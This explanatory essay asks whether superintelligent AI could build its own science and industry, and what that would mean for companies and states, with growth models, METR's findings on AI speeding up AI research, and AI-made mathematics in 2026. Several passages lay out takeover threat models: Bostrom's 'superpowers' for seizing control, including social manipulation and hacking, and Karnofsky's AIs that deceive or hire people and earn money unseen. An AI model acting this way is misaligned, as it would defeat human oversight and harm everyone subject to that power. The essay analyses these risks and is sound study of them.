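# Could superintelligent machines create their own science and industry, and what would that do to the balance between companies and states?

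## What does it mean for machines to create their own science and industry?

Machines would have their own science and industry if artificial intelligence (AI) did the research, turned the results into technology, and built and ran the mines, power plants and factories that use it, with little help from people. No economy works this way today. Factories already use many robots, but people still design most of them, install and repair them, and decide what they should make. An economy not limited by the supply of human workers might grow much faster than any that exists, and whoever first controlled one might become more powerful than any competitor, including governments.

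### The main terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost. An AGI could take over the whole job of an accountant who works from home, including reading the client's emails, chasing missing receipts and filing the tax return. It could do the same for a lawyer or a chip designer. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets the threshold at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) sets it higher, at performance above at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The difference is smaller in practice than it sounds, because AI abilities are so uneven. A system that reached the median in its weak areas would already be far above any human in its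 strong ones.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every cognitive task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work made the term common, did not count the chess computer Deep Blue as superintelligent because it was good at only one thing. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also excluded corporations and the scientific community, partly because nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Genewein and colleagues offer a more concrete yardstick. A superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in an entire specialised research field, who had ten years to work on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It would do so perhaps ten times faster. It would still be subject to physical law and the limits of computation, and Genewein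 and colleagues add that it would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent".

A technology stack is a set of layers that depend on one another, from raw materials, energy and tools up to chips and software. The processor that runs an AI model depends on many of these layers. A firm such as Nvidia designs the processor, using computers that contain earlier processors. A manufacturer such as TSMC, in Taiwan, prints the design onto discs of extremely pure silicon, and for the finest patterns it needs lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Those machines make their light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, tens of thousands of times a second, and steer it with mirrors from the German firm Zeiss. This production also depends on quartz mines, chemical works, water purification plants, power stations, and the technicians who keep them running. An AI system that designed a better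 processor would have improved only one layer. To create its own industry in the full sense, it would also have to supply or replace the others.

A world order here means the arrangement in which sovereign states hold final authority over territory and armed force, and limit one another's power. In October 2022, the US government restricted sales of the most advanced AI processors to China, and Nvidia, one of the richest American companies, had to comply despite its strong commercial interest in selling them. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, China restricted exports of several rare-earth metals that American manufacturers needed. The political worry about machine-made industry is that governments might lose the ability to overrule companies and to put pressure on each other in these ways.

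### From Good to Amodei

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described this idea in a technical report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He expected that once a machine could design a better machine, people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and nobody would need to work.

Three years later, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, predicted an "explosive development in science", with progress far faster than ever before, major medical advances every month and human scientists perhaps playing a lesser role. The main machines would also design cheaper robots to do physical work. The robots' "brains" would probably sit inside the main machines and direct the bodies by constant communication, and the robots would be efficient enough to cause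 unemployment. Because several machines might come into conflict, Good wanted there to be, sooner or later, a single machine under United Nations control. He suggested, not altogether seriously, that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines might meet at a summit conference and decide to join themselves into one, which was "a possible route to world government". His guess for the date was 1978. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely.

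In the widely quoted *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good valued the machine at one "megakeynes", a million times the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world, which another writer had estimated at £100 billion or more. He conceded that the machine's value could instead be negative.

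Good said little about what the machines would make. In a 2003 essay, Bostrom expected a superintelligence to develop molecular manufacturing, the construction of objects with molecular precision. He thought it would use this to build very powerful computers, self-reproducing space probes and weapons "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power". He also warned that the builders might design the system to serve only themselves or whoever had commissioned it.

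Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists six "cognitive superpowers", abilities that would matter to an AI system trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter on them, gives them as intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Technology research would yield military force, surveillance and space transport, and economic productivity would pay for the rest. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation, so being the world's best engineer would not be enough.

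Holden Karnofsky, a writer and philanthropist who works on AI risk, doubted that the argument required superhuman abilities, since large numbers of AIs might be enough. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he imagined a system with roughly human abilities, arriving around 2036, that cost far more to train than to run. On the estimates he used, the computers that had trained it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each, more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and could research how to run more copies on the same hardware.

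In October 2024, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called this population of machines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in *Machines of Loving Grace*, and the name stuck. The phrase is short for a fairly exact description, which Amodei (2026) repeated in *The Adolescence of Technology*. In it, the model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can use everything a remote worker can use, and it can carry out tasks lasting days or weeks without supervision. Millions of copies run at once, at 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or together. The model has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment and robots through a computer, and in theory it could design new ones for its own use.

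Amodei thinks such a country would still face limits. He wrote in 2024 that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", because cells take days to grow and clinical trials take years. He guessed that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, but was very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one. By January 2026 his emphasis had moved to danger. He thought such AI might be one or two years away, though possibly much further, and Fortune (2026) reported his warning that it might pose "the single most serious national security threat" in a century. He runs one of the companies that would own the datacenter, so he sees the technology up close and has a large stake in it.

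### The chain of claims

The modern argument joins these older ideas into a sequence, and MacAskill and Moorhouse set out its technical half. In their account, AI first improves AI research, which produces an intelligence explosion. Abundant machine researchers then speed up science and engineering generally, in a technology explosion. The new technology drives an industrial explosion, in which physical production grows very fast.

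MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the pace they have in mind by replaying the century after 1925 at ten times the speed. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and people walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

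Adding the political half gives six claims:

1. **AI research outgrows human research.** Research effort, the total amount of research thinking done by people and AI together, comes to consist mostly of machine work and rises far faster than the number of human scientists ever has.
2. **Its discoveries become usable technology.** A formula for a better battery has to survive the laboratory, then the pilot plant, and then ten thousand charging cycles.
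3. **Machines build the industry.** Robots and automated factories produce more robots and more factories, along with the power supply to run them.
4. **That industry comes to need few people or none.** At the limit it becomes a self-sufficient industrial base, a set of mines, power plants and factories that can maintain and copy itself without human workers.
5. **One developer gets far ahead.** Its lead grows into what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, large enough to let it dominate all rivals.
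6. **Existing institutions cannot restrain whoever controls the result.** Courts, regulators, voters, armies and foreign governments all turn out to be too slow or too weak.

Each claim can fail even if the ones before it hold. AI might design a thousand promising drugs in a month, but trials could still take years, so an explosion in research would only speed up medicine. Automated factories might spread across a continent and still depend on a few hundred thousand repair technicians, who could go on strike. All the technical claims might come true in the United States and China within weeks of each other, making both enormously rich without letting either dominate. A single company might also pull far ahead of its competitors and still obey a court order because police could arrest its executives.

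The computer scientist Ernest Davis has questioned an assumption behind several of these claims, that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans mastery over other animals. Davis, whose review *Superintelligence 8* quotes, replied that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse.

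The political claims could come true even if the industrial ones turned out wrong, because a developer with unmatched hacking tools might coerce its rivals without owning any robots. Self-sufficient industry would make that power more durable. A developer with its own complete technology stack would no longer need foreign chipmaking machines or domestic electricians, so losing access to them would not stop it.

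### Who would hold the power

"Whoever controls the result" could be a company, a state, or the machines themselves.

The company would be a private firm that builds the most capable AI models, called a frontier company. It has no territory or army, and its formal power rests on property and contract law, which the state enforces. In practice, its power would belong to the few people whose instructions the machines follow, and that group might be smaller than the board of directors.

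A state could gain this capability by building the machines itself, buying their services, or taking over a company that had built them. It already has things a company lacks, including soldiers, courts and the right to tax. Its citizens would have to worry about what their government did with machines that could replace its soldiers and officials, and other countries would have to worry about being left behind.

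The machines would hold the power if nobody could correct them. The usual route to this is misalignment, in which an AI system acts on different goals from those its developers intended. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore list "AI takeover" separately from takeover by the people who control superintelligence. Karnofsky stresses that the machines would not need bodies at first, since they could hire or deceive people, earn money online and operate equipment remotely.

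Protecting against one of these holders of power can do nothing about another, or can even strengthen it. If a government seizes a company that has become too strong, the government gains that power. If many companies own equally good systems, no single owner can dominate, but Karnofsky argues that this balance would give little protection if the systems acted together towards goals that people did not share. It can also be unclear who holds the power. A defence ministry might own its AI on paper but depend on a company's engineers to keep it running, and those engineers might be approving plans that the machines wrote and that no person has time to check.

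## Could machine research outrun human science?

The world has roughly ten million researchers, and human research effort grows by about 4% a year. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power needed to run a model of any given ability falls about tenfold. Together these trends would let developers run 25 times as many copies each year, a growth rate some 600 times the human one. This makes little difference to science while machines do only a small part of the research. But once they do as much as people, total research effort starts to grow at close to the machine rate.

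How much faster science would then move is harder to say, since a laboratory with twice the staff rarely makes twice the discoveries.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a formula from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = αS^λA^(−β)

A is the level of technology, which economists measure by how much an economy produces from the same labour and equipment, and S is research effort. The constant α (alpha) converts effort into progress, and economists choose its value to make the formula fit the historical record.

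The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ were 1, twice the effort would bring twice the progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75, at which a hundred times the effort brings only about 30 times the progress. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. They use 2.4, at which each doubling of the level of technology cuts the progress from a given amount of effort to less than a fifth of what it was. Both values come from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who assumed λ and fitted β to data for 1930 to 2015.

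When research effort grows 4% a year, progress settles at λ × 4% ÷ β, or 1.25% a year. Over a century, that makes technology about 3.5 times as productive. "A century in a decade" therefore means progress of 12.5% a year, ten times the usual pace, for ten years.

Reaching that pace at once takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times today's effort. To maintain it, effort then has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, because ideas get harder to find ten times as quickly. Ten years of 40% growth multiplies effort by another 29, bringing it to about 620 times today's level (21.5 × 29). Without the initial jump, effort would have to roughly double every year, reaching about a thousand times today's level after a decade.

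Even the conservative scenario in the paper goes far beyond that. It begins when machines match human research effort, and it assumes that power shortages have by then stopped training runs from getting any larger, and that AI does not speed up its own improvement. Better algorithms still make the models 10,000 times more efficient over the decade, and the computing power for running them grows a thousandfold. Research effort therefore rises ten-million-fold, about five times a year. Put into the formula, this makes technology about 50 times as productive, which would take more than 300 years at the present pace. (That figure comes from working in yearly steps. Solving the equation continuously gives about 33 times and 280 years, which hardly affects the argument.)

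The trouble is how far this stretches the evidence. Between 1930 and 2020 the effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold, and the scenario takes an exponent suited to that period and applies it to a rise of ten million. MacAskill and Moorhouse look at a less generous possibility in a footnote, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. As researchers multiply, they first take up all the work that people can do side by side, until almost nothing is left except waiting for experiments that have to follow one another. To model this, the footnote replaces the power of S with its logarithm:

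growth rate of technology = θ ln(S)

The constant θ (theta) has the same role as α. In this formula, every tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the pace of progress. The footnote omits β and sets the units so that a small increase in today's effort has the same effect as it would with λ = 0.75. The ten-million-fold rise then lifts growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, about 13 times the present pace. In the original formula, the same rise would multiply the pace by almost 180,000 before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

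Progress would also reach the thirteenfold pace only at the end of the decade. If effort climbs steadily, the average is about seven times, so ten years would bring roughly 70 years of progress, and fewer once β is included again. A sevenfold speed-up would still be faster than anything on record, but MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that on this version the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear". The two formulas differ little for a single doubling of effort, giving 1.7 and 1.5 times the pace. Research effort has never grown even a hundredfold in ten years, so there is no historical case that could decide between them.

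### When the research is on AI itself

The conservative scenario leaves out the feedback loop behind Good's intelligence explosion. Many inventions help their inventors without setting off an explosion, and MacAskill and Moorhouse give the photocopier as an example. The Xerox 914, released in 1959, saved researchers trips to the library. Some of those researchers were working on Xerox's next photocopier, but this feedback loop was so weak that it died out almost at once. For the AI loop to sustain itself, each doubling of research effort has to at least double the AI's performance, and this has to hold through many doublings.

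Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies the same formula to the case in which AIs do all the research. Research effort is then computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the AI software, which A now represents. If computing power stays fixed, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), so each gain in efficiency speeds up the next if λ is larger than β and slows it down if λ is smaller.

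The values for the whole economy, 0.75 and 2.4, fail this test badly. But they describe a different quantity, and good ideas may run out more slowly in software. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates that doubling research effort generally more than doubled the performance or efficiency of several kinds of software. They give an AI-driven loop a roughly even chance of accelerating. AI researchers gave similar odds in a survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median respondent gave a 41–60% chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years, was broadly correct. The median answer had been in the same band since 2016.

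In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad criticised a strong form of the idea, in which the growth of machine intelligence keeps accelerating until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. He thinks such a large claim needs much better evidence than its supporters have offered. Chip research is a standard example of ideas getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that one slow step can hold up all the others, and that computing runs into physical limits. He also notes that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, as in chess.

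Ord accepts much of this but reaches a different conclusion. Many models of the feedback loop produce a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord thinks this is partly a result of treating improvement as continuous. In reality, a person or machine has to design, train and test each new system before it can contribute. Ord calls the length of each cycle the generation time, and proves that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

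An old toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord discusses, shows how this works. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. The next doubling then takes them one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings take place within four years. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory has to make the new chips. The first four doublings take as long as before, and each later one takes three months. Speed now stays finite, but it still grows 16-fold a year, or about a millionfold in five years, if nothing else gets in the way.

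Ord broadly expects growth to accelerate while machines take over from people, settle into a very fast exponential once the improvement loop cannot get any shorter, and finally flatten out. The minimum time varies widely between loops. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, improving its training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades. Growth might flatten well below any theoretical maximum of intelligence because of the limits of silicon, the limits of neural networks as a design, or a lack of training data.

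He also answers the point about chess. Chess ratings are logarithms of playing strength, so a straight line on a graph of ratings is exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. But reports of exponential progress in AI also depend on the choice of scale.

Ord and Thorstad therefore hold similar views on growth curves that run to infinity. Thorstad's arguments are weaker against a very fast burst of growth that then stops. A developer whose software became a millionfold more efficient before the curve flattened would have gained most of the advantage on which the political argument depends. Genewein and colleagues cite Thorstad for the view that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. They note that the automation of AI research has only just started and that nobody knows at what point frictions will slow it.

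### The speed-up at Anthropic

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published evidence that AI had begun to speed up its own development. METR had spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about 15 of its employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

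The main public measurement is an index that combines scores on many tests with checkable answers. Progress on it had sped up 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Overall, METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old pace.

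METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but stressed that it had no decisive evidence and that Anthropic's own staff disagreed. It was confident that faster growth in the size of training runs did not explain the acceleration. It also reported that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact training tasks independently. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a group of forecasters calculated that these figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Before METR's assessment, the most bullish of them had given even odds that AI would be able to replace a company's human AI researchers completely before 2029. Afterwards, all of them thought this would probably happen in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

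Outsiders can examine the trend in test scores, but they have to take the most important claims, the explanation for the trend and the view that it will continue, largely on trust. Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for naming AI as the main cause. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. According to public summaries, METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

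In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold, which concerns AI making progress dramatically faster. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

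Cotra argues that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take much more than a doubling of research labour. Better software and larger training runs both improve AI, so if training runs grow no faster than before, software progress has to be two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments stays the same, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or about four to nine times. After some months at the faster pace, new ideas are also harder to find, which brings Cotra's estimate to roughly tenfold. Staff estimates in informal polls at Anthropic ran as high as 12 times, though METR gave them little weight because nobody had thought about them for long.

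Much depends here on the assumption about experiments, which Tadepalli (2026) disputes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. A company whose researchers suddenly get much more done has good reason to give them more computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. In this model, if the computing power for experiments rises in proportion to the AI assistance, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. METR had excluded the growth of training runs as a cause, but the computing power used to test new ideas is separate from that. On Tadepalli's account, part of the speed-up came from hardware that Anthropic had to buy or rent, and a feedback loop that needs more hardware at each step is slower than one that runs on software alone.

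### How long a task can AI finish?

METR's other widely used measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly in software. On coding and optimisation, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

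Equal multiples on this scale can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Beyond 30 minutes, the relation between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI is close to regular, so the recent gains are better evidence of progress than some of the early ones.

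The bigger doubt is whether success on these tests carries over to other kinds of task. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its researchers, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and a computer rewards its successes, works best where a computer can recognise success. It is less suited to choosing a research direction, because the choice may take years to prove right or wrong. Ord also argues that even an infinite time horizon would show perfect reliability only on the kinds of task in the test.

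Work inside the companies also looks messier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's measure with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real research tasks have vague goals and missing context, and nobody has prepared them for a test. The growth of the horizon is good evidence that AI can take over more and more of the well-defined work inside a project. There is much less evidence that AI can judge which projects to start, and that judgement is a large part of what research effort means in the formula.

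### Waiting for experiments

Most sciences depend on physical processes as well as thinking, which the argument so far has left out. Suppose a project lasts 100 weeks, with 80 spent on thought and analysis and 20 spent waiting for a material to age or a culture to grow. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the project takes 8 + 20 = 28 weeks, which is 3.6 times faster. Making the thinking a hundred times faster cuts the total to 20.8 weeks. Even with infinitely fast thinking, the project would still take 20 weeks, so the speed-up cannot exceed five times. A tenfold speed-up would require waiting to make up less than 10% of the original project time.

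Economists call a more general form of this argument "weak links," a term Charles Jones used for economies in which a failure at one stage spoils the output of all the others. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, applies the same reasoning to AI. When machines make some tasks very cheap, the economy's growth comes to depend on the essential tasks that remain hard to improve. The paper extends this to research, where a single stage that resists automation can keep progress from exploding even if machines do everything else without limit.

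How tight the limit is depends on how well extra thought can make up for a shortage of experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when one input cannot replace the other at all and rises as replacement gets easier. If experiments account for 20% of the input to research and their number stays fixed, unlimited thought gives these maximum speed-ups:

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed-up |
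|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 5 times |
| 0.67 | 25 times |
| 0.8 | 625 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

The 100-week project corresponds to the second row. Modest changes in the elasticity determine whether science goes five times faster or has almost no practical speed limit, and the elasticity is very hard to estimate for amounts of thought that no laboratory has ever had. The original formula in MacAskill and Moorhouse has no separate term for experiments, which amounts to assuming that they never limit progress.

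Results from Anthropic partly test whether a shortage of computing power would hold back research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra labour has already made researchers there about twice as fast without leaving them short of computing power for experiments, and that this rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks. If experiments have a weight of 45%, as in Tadepalli's model, an elasticity of 0.5 would cap the speed-up in software at about 2.2 times, and Cotra's estimate of two to three times would be near or above that cap. But if Anthropic expanded its computing power for experiments at the same time, as Tadepalli suspects, the results are much weaker evidence against a bottleneck. Davidson also thinks a shortage of computing power could still set in later. Some improvements to algorithms may show up only in larger training runs, in which case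 progress would slow if the runs stopped growing.

AI research is a favourable case, too, because its experiments run on computers. For the other sciences, MacAskill and Moorhouse have several replies, the best of which is that machines could choose experiments better. Human researchers run many uninformative experiments because thinking through all the alternatives would take too long. With abundant machine labour, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of thought to designing one expensive experiment and analysing all its results. Suppose the 20 weeks of waiting in the example consist of five four-week rounds, and better planning gets the answer in two. The waiting falls to 8 weeks, and the ceiling rises from 5 to 12.5.

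Simulation can remove the need for some rounds of physical experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this in parts of biochemistry, materials science and robotics, and think AI could also get more out of existing data. But a simulation is only as good as the measurements behind it, so this works best close to what scientists already understand. For a new class of drug, somebody still has to find out what it does in a living body.

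Running experiments in parallel helps when experiments are waiting in a queue. With a hundred test rigs, researchers can test a hundred alloys in the time it takes to test one. The limit then becomes how much equipment is available. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people directed by AI to build it at first, and robots later. Parallel work cannot shorten an experiment that is inherently slow. A trial of whether a treatment prevents dementia over ten years takes ten years regardless of how many patients enroll, unless researchers find an early sign in the blood that reliably predicts the result.

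The last reply is that progress would be uneven but only the average matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a century of progress could fit into a decade even if medicine and high-energy physics stood still, provided that mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields moved fast enough. AI systems have already produced a burst of mathematical proofs without a laboratory. But the weak-links argument also applies here, because the value of progress in one field depends on what other fields can do with it. A better design for a fusion reactor is of little use until there is a wall material that survives years of neutron bombardment, and testing one requires a neutron source and a good deal of time.

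To build their own industry, machines would need advances in materials, energy, chemistry and manufacturing, where experiments take up a large share of the work. Average progress across all sciences is therefore also the wrong measure. A decade that brought a century's worth of progress in mathematics but fifteen years' worth in metallurgy would be extraordinary for science, yet it might improve steelmaking rather little.

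## Has AI begun to produce new science?

AI has produced a great deal of new mathematics since May 2026, including proofs of statements that people had worked on for decades. It has also produced new molecules, viruses and laboratory recipes, though fewer of them. For an economy that creates its own science, it matters how much of the work behind these results the machines did. Solving a problem that somebody else has set is only part of research, and four levels of originality help to separate it from the rest:

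1. **Solving.** The researcher settles a question that someone else has posed, using known methods.
2. **Inventing.** The answer needs a new method or a new object, as when Newton and Leibniz developed calculus.
3. **Opening.** The work gives other researchers questions or tools that they take up. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of such questions.
4. **Founding.** The researcher decides, unprompted, what is worth studying and builds a field around it, as Claude Shannon did for information in 1948.

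Difficulty is a separate matter, because a problem can stay open for a century and then be solved by a clever combination of methods that everyone in the field already knew.

### The proofs of 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model produced results on roughly one in eleven. About 63% of the 372 results are full solutions, and another 27% settle special cases. On average, each result took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Only 21% are counterexamples, so the model did much more than look for exceptions.

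Some of the solutions use known methods where nobody had thought to try them. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite trick of replacing a curved space with a certain object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. He found the trick in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two almost unrelated problems.

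Another of the October papers concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the interesting zeros have real part 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part greater than 7/8. Earlier proofs had excluded zeros only from a thin, narrowing region. Leech and colleagues rate the result as unprecedented but low in originality, because the paper's stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible.

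Six weeks later Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's models, proved the full hypothesis in a generalised form. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) puts the proof at 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at a line a second, day and night, would take more than six months. It will take a while to find out how many new ideas it contains.

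The Unique Games proof, also from October, is a better candidate for invention. Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture is about puzzles made of many rules, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. The conjecture states that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which almost all the rules can hold at once from those in which almost none can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a huge family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

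Suppose a host wants to split guests between two rooms so as to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. A fast method from the 1990s always separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best possible split. The new theorem implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, and it sets similar limits for many other optimisation problems.

Proofs in this area often write a possible solution in a redundant code, so that a few random checks will reveal any mistakes. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for years, read the paper the night it came out. Few people were better placed to recognise a borrowed construction. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her first impressions, sent as text messages, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She wrote that the proof uses a completely new code, with a recursive construction unlike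 the standard ones, and called it "some alien craziness". She also found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, and suspected that a more natural proof might exist.

The same release contained a faster way to multiply square matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables with n rows takes about n³ steps by the school method, and the best earlier methods had lowered the exponent to about 2.37. OpenAI's model lowered it to exactly 9/4, using what Aaronson describes as a completely different approach. In November, the company also proved that no method can achieve a lower exponent. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that this proof astonished him even more than the faster method, because proving any limit above 2 had seemed almost as hard as settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

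The exotic spheres are literally new objects. Mathematicians regard two spaces as the same in a loose sense if one can be stretched into the other without tearing, and in a stricter sense if this can also be done without creasing. In 1956 John Milnor found seven-dimensional spheres that are the same as the ordinary one in the loose sense but not the strict one. Here again, people had long asked whether such spheres exist in four dimensions, but nobody knew until an internal OpenAI model constructed some in six papers dated 4 December 2026. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the main result has a proof in Lean.

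### Who deserves the credit?

Yang–Mills theory, which dates from 1954, describes electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces. Physicists routinely use it with approximations and simulations, but as 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) explains, nobody had shown that the exact quantum theory follows from sensible axioms. OpenAI's model did this in October for the pure theory in four dimensions. That is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, showing that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, remained open.

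OpenAI took the proof to David Gross, a Nobel laureate in physics, who formed a committee of five to examine it. Their statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), accepts the result but makes two complaints. One is that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills. A computer can check that a proof is valid, but people had to ask whether this one proved what OpenAI had announced. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

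The other complaint is that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work behind the construction. This makes the originality of the result harder to judge, because a reader who does not know the field will mistake borrowed ideas for new ones. Moshkovitz had a similar problem with the Unique Games paper. She found its citations often irrelevant and confusing. The Yang–Mills construction relies so heavily on earlier human work that it seems closer to solving than to inventing, however hard the last steps were.

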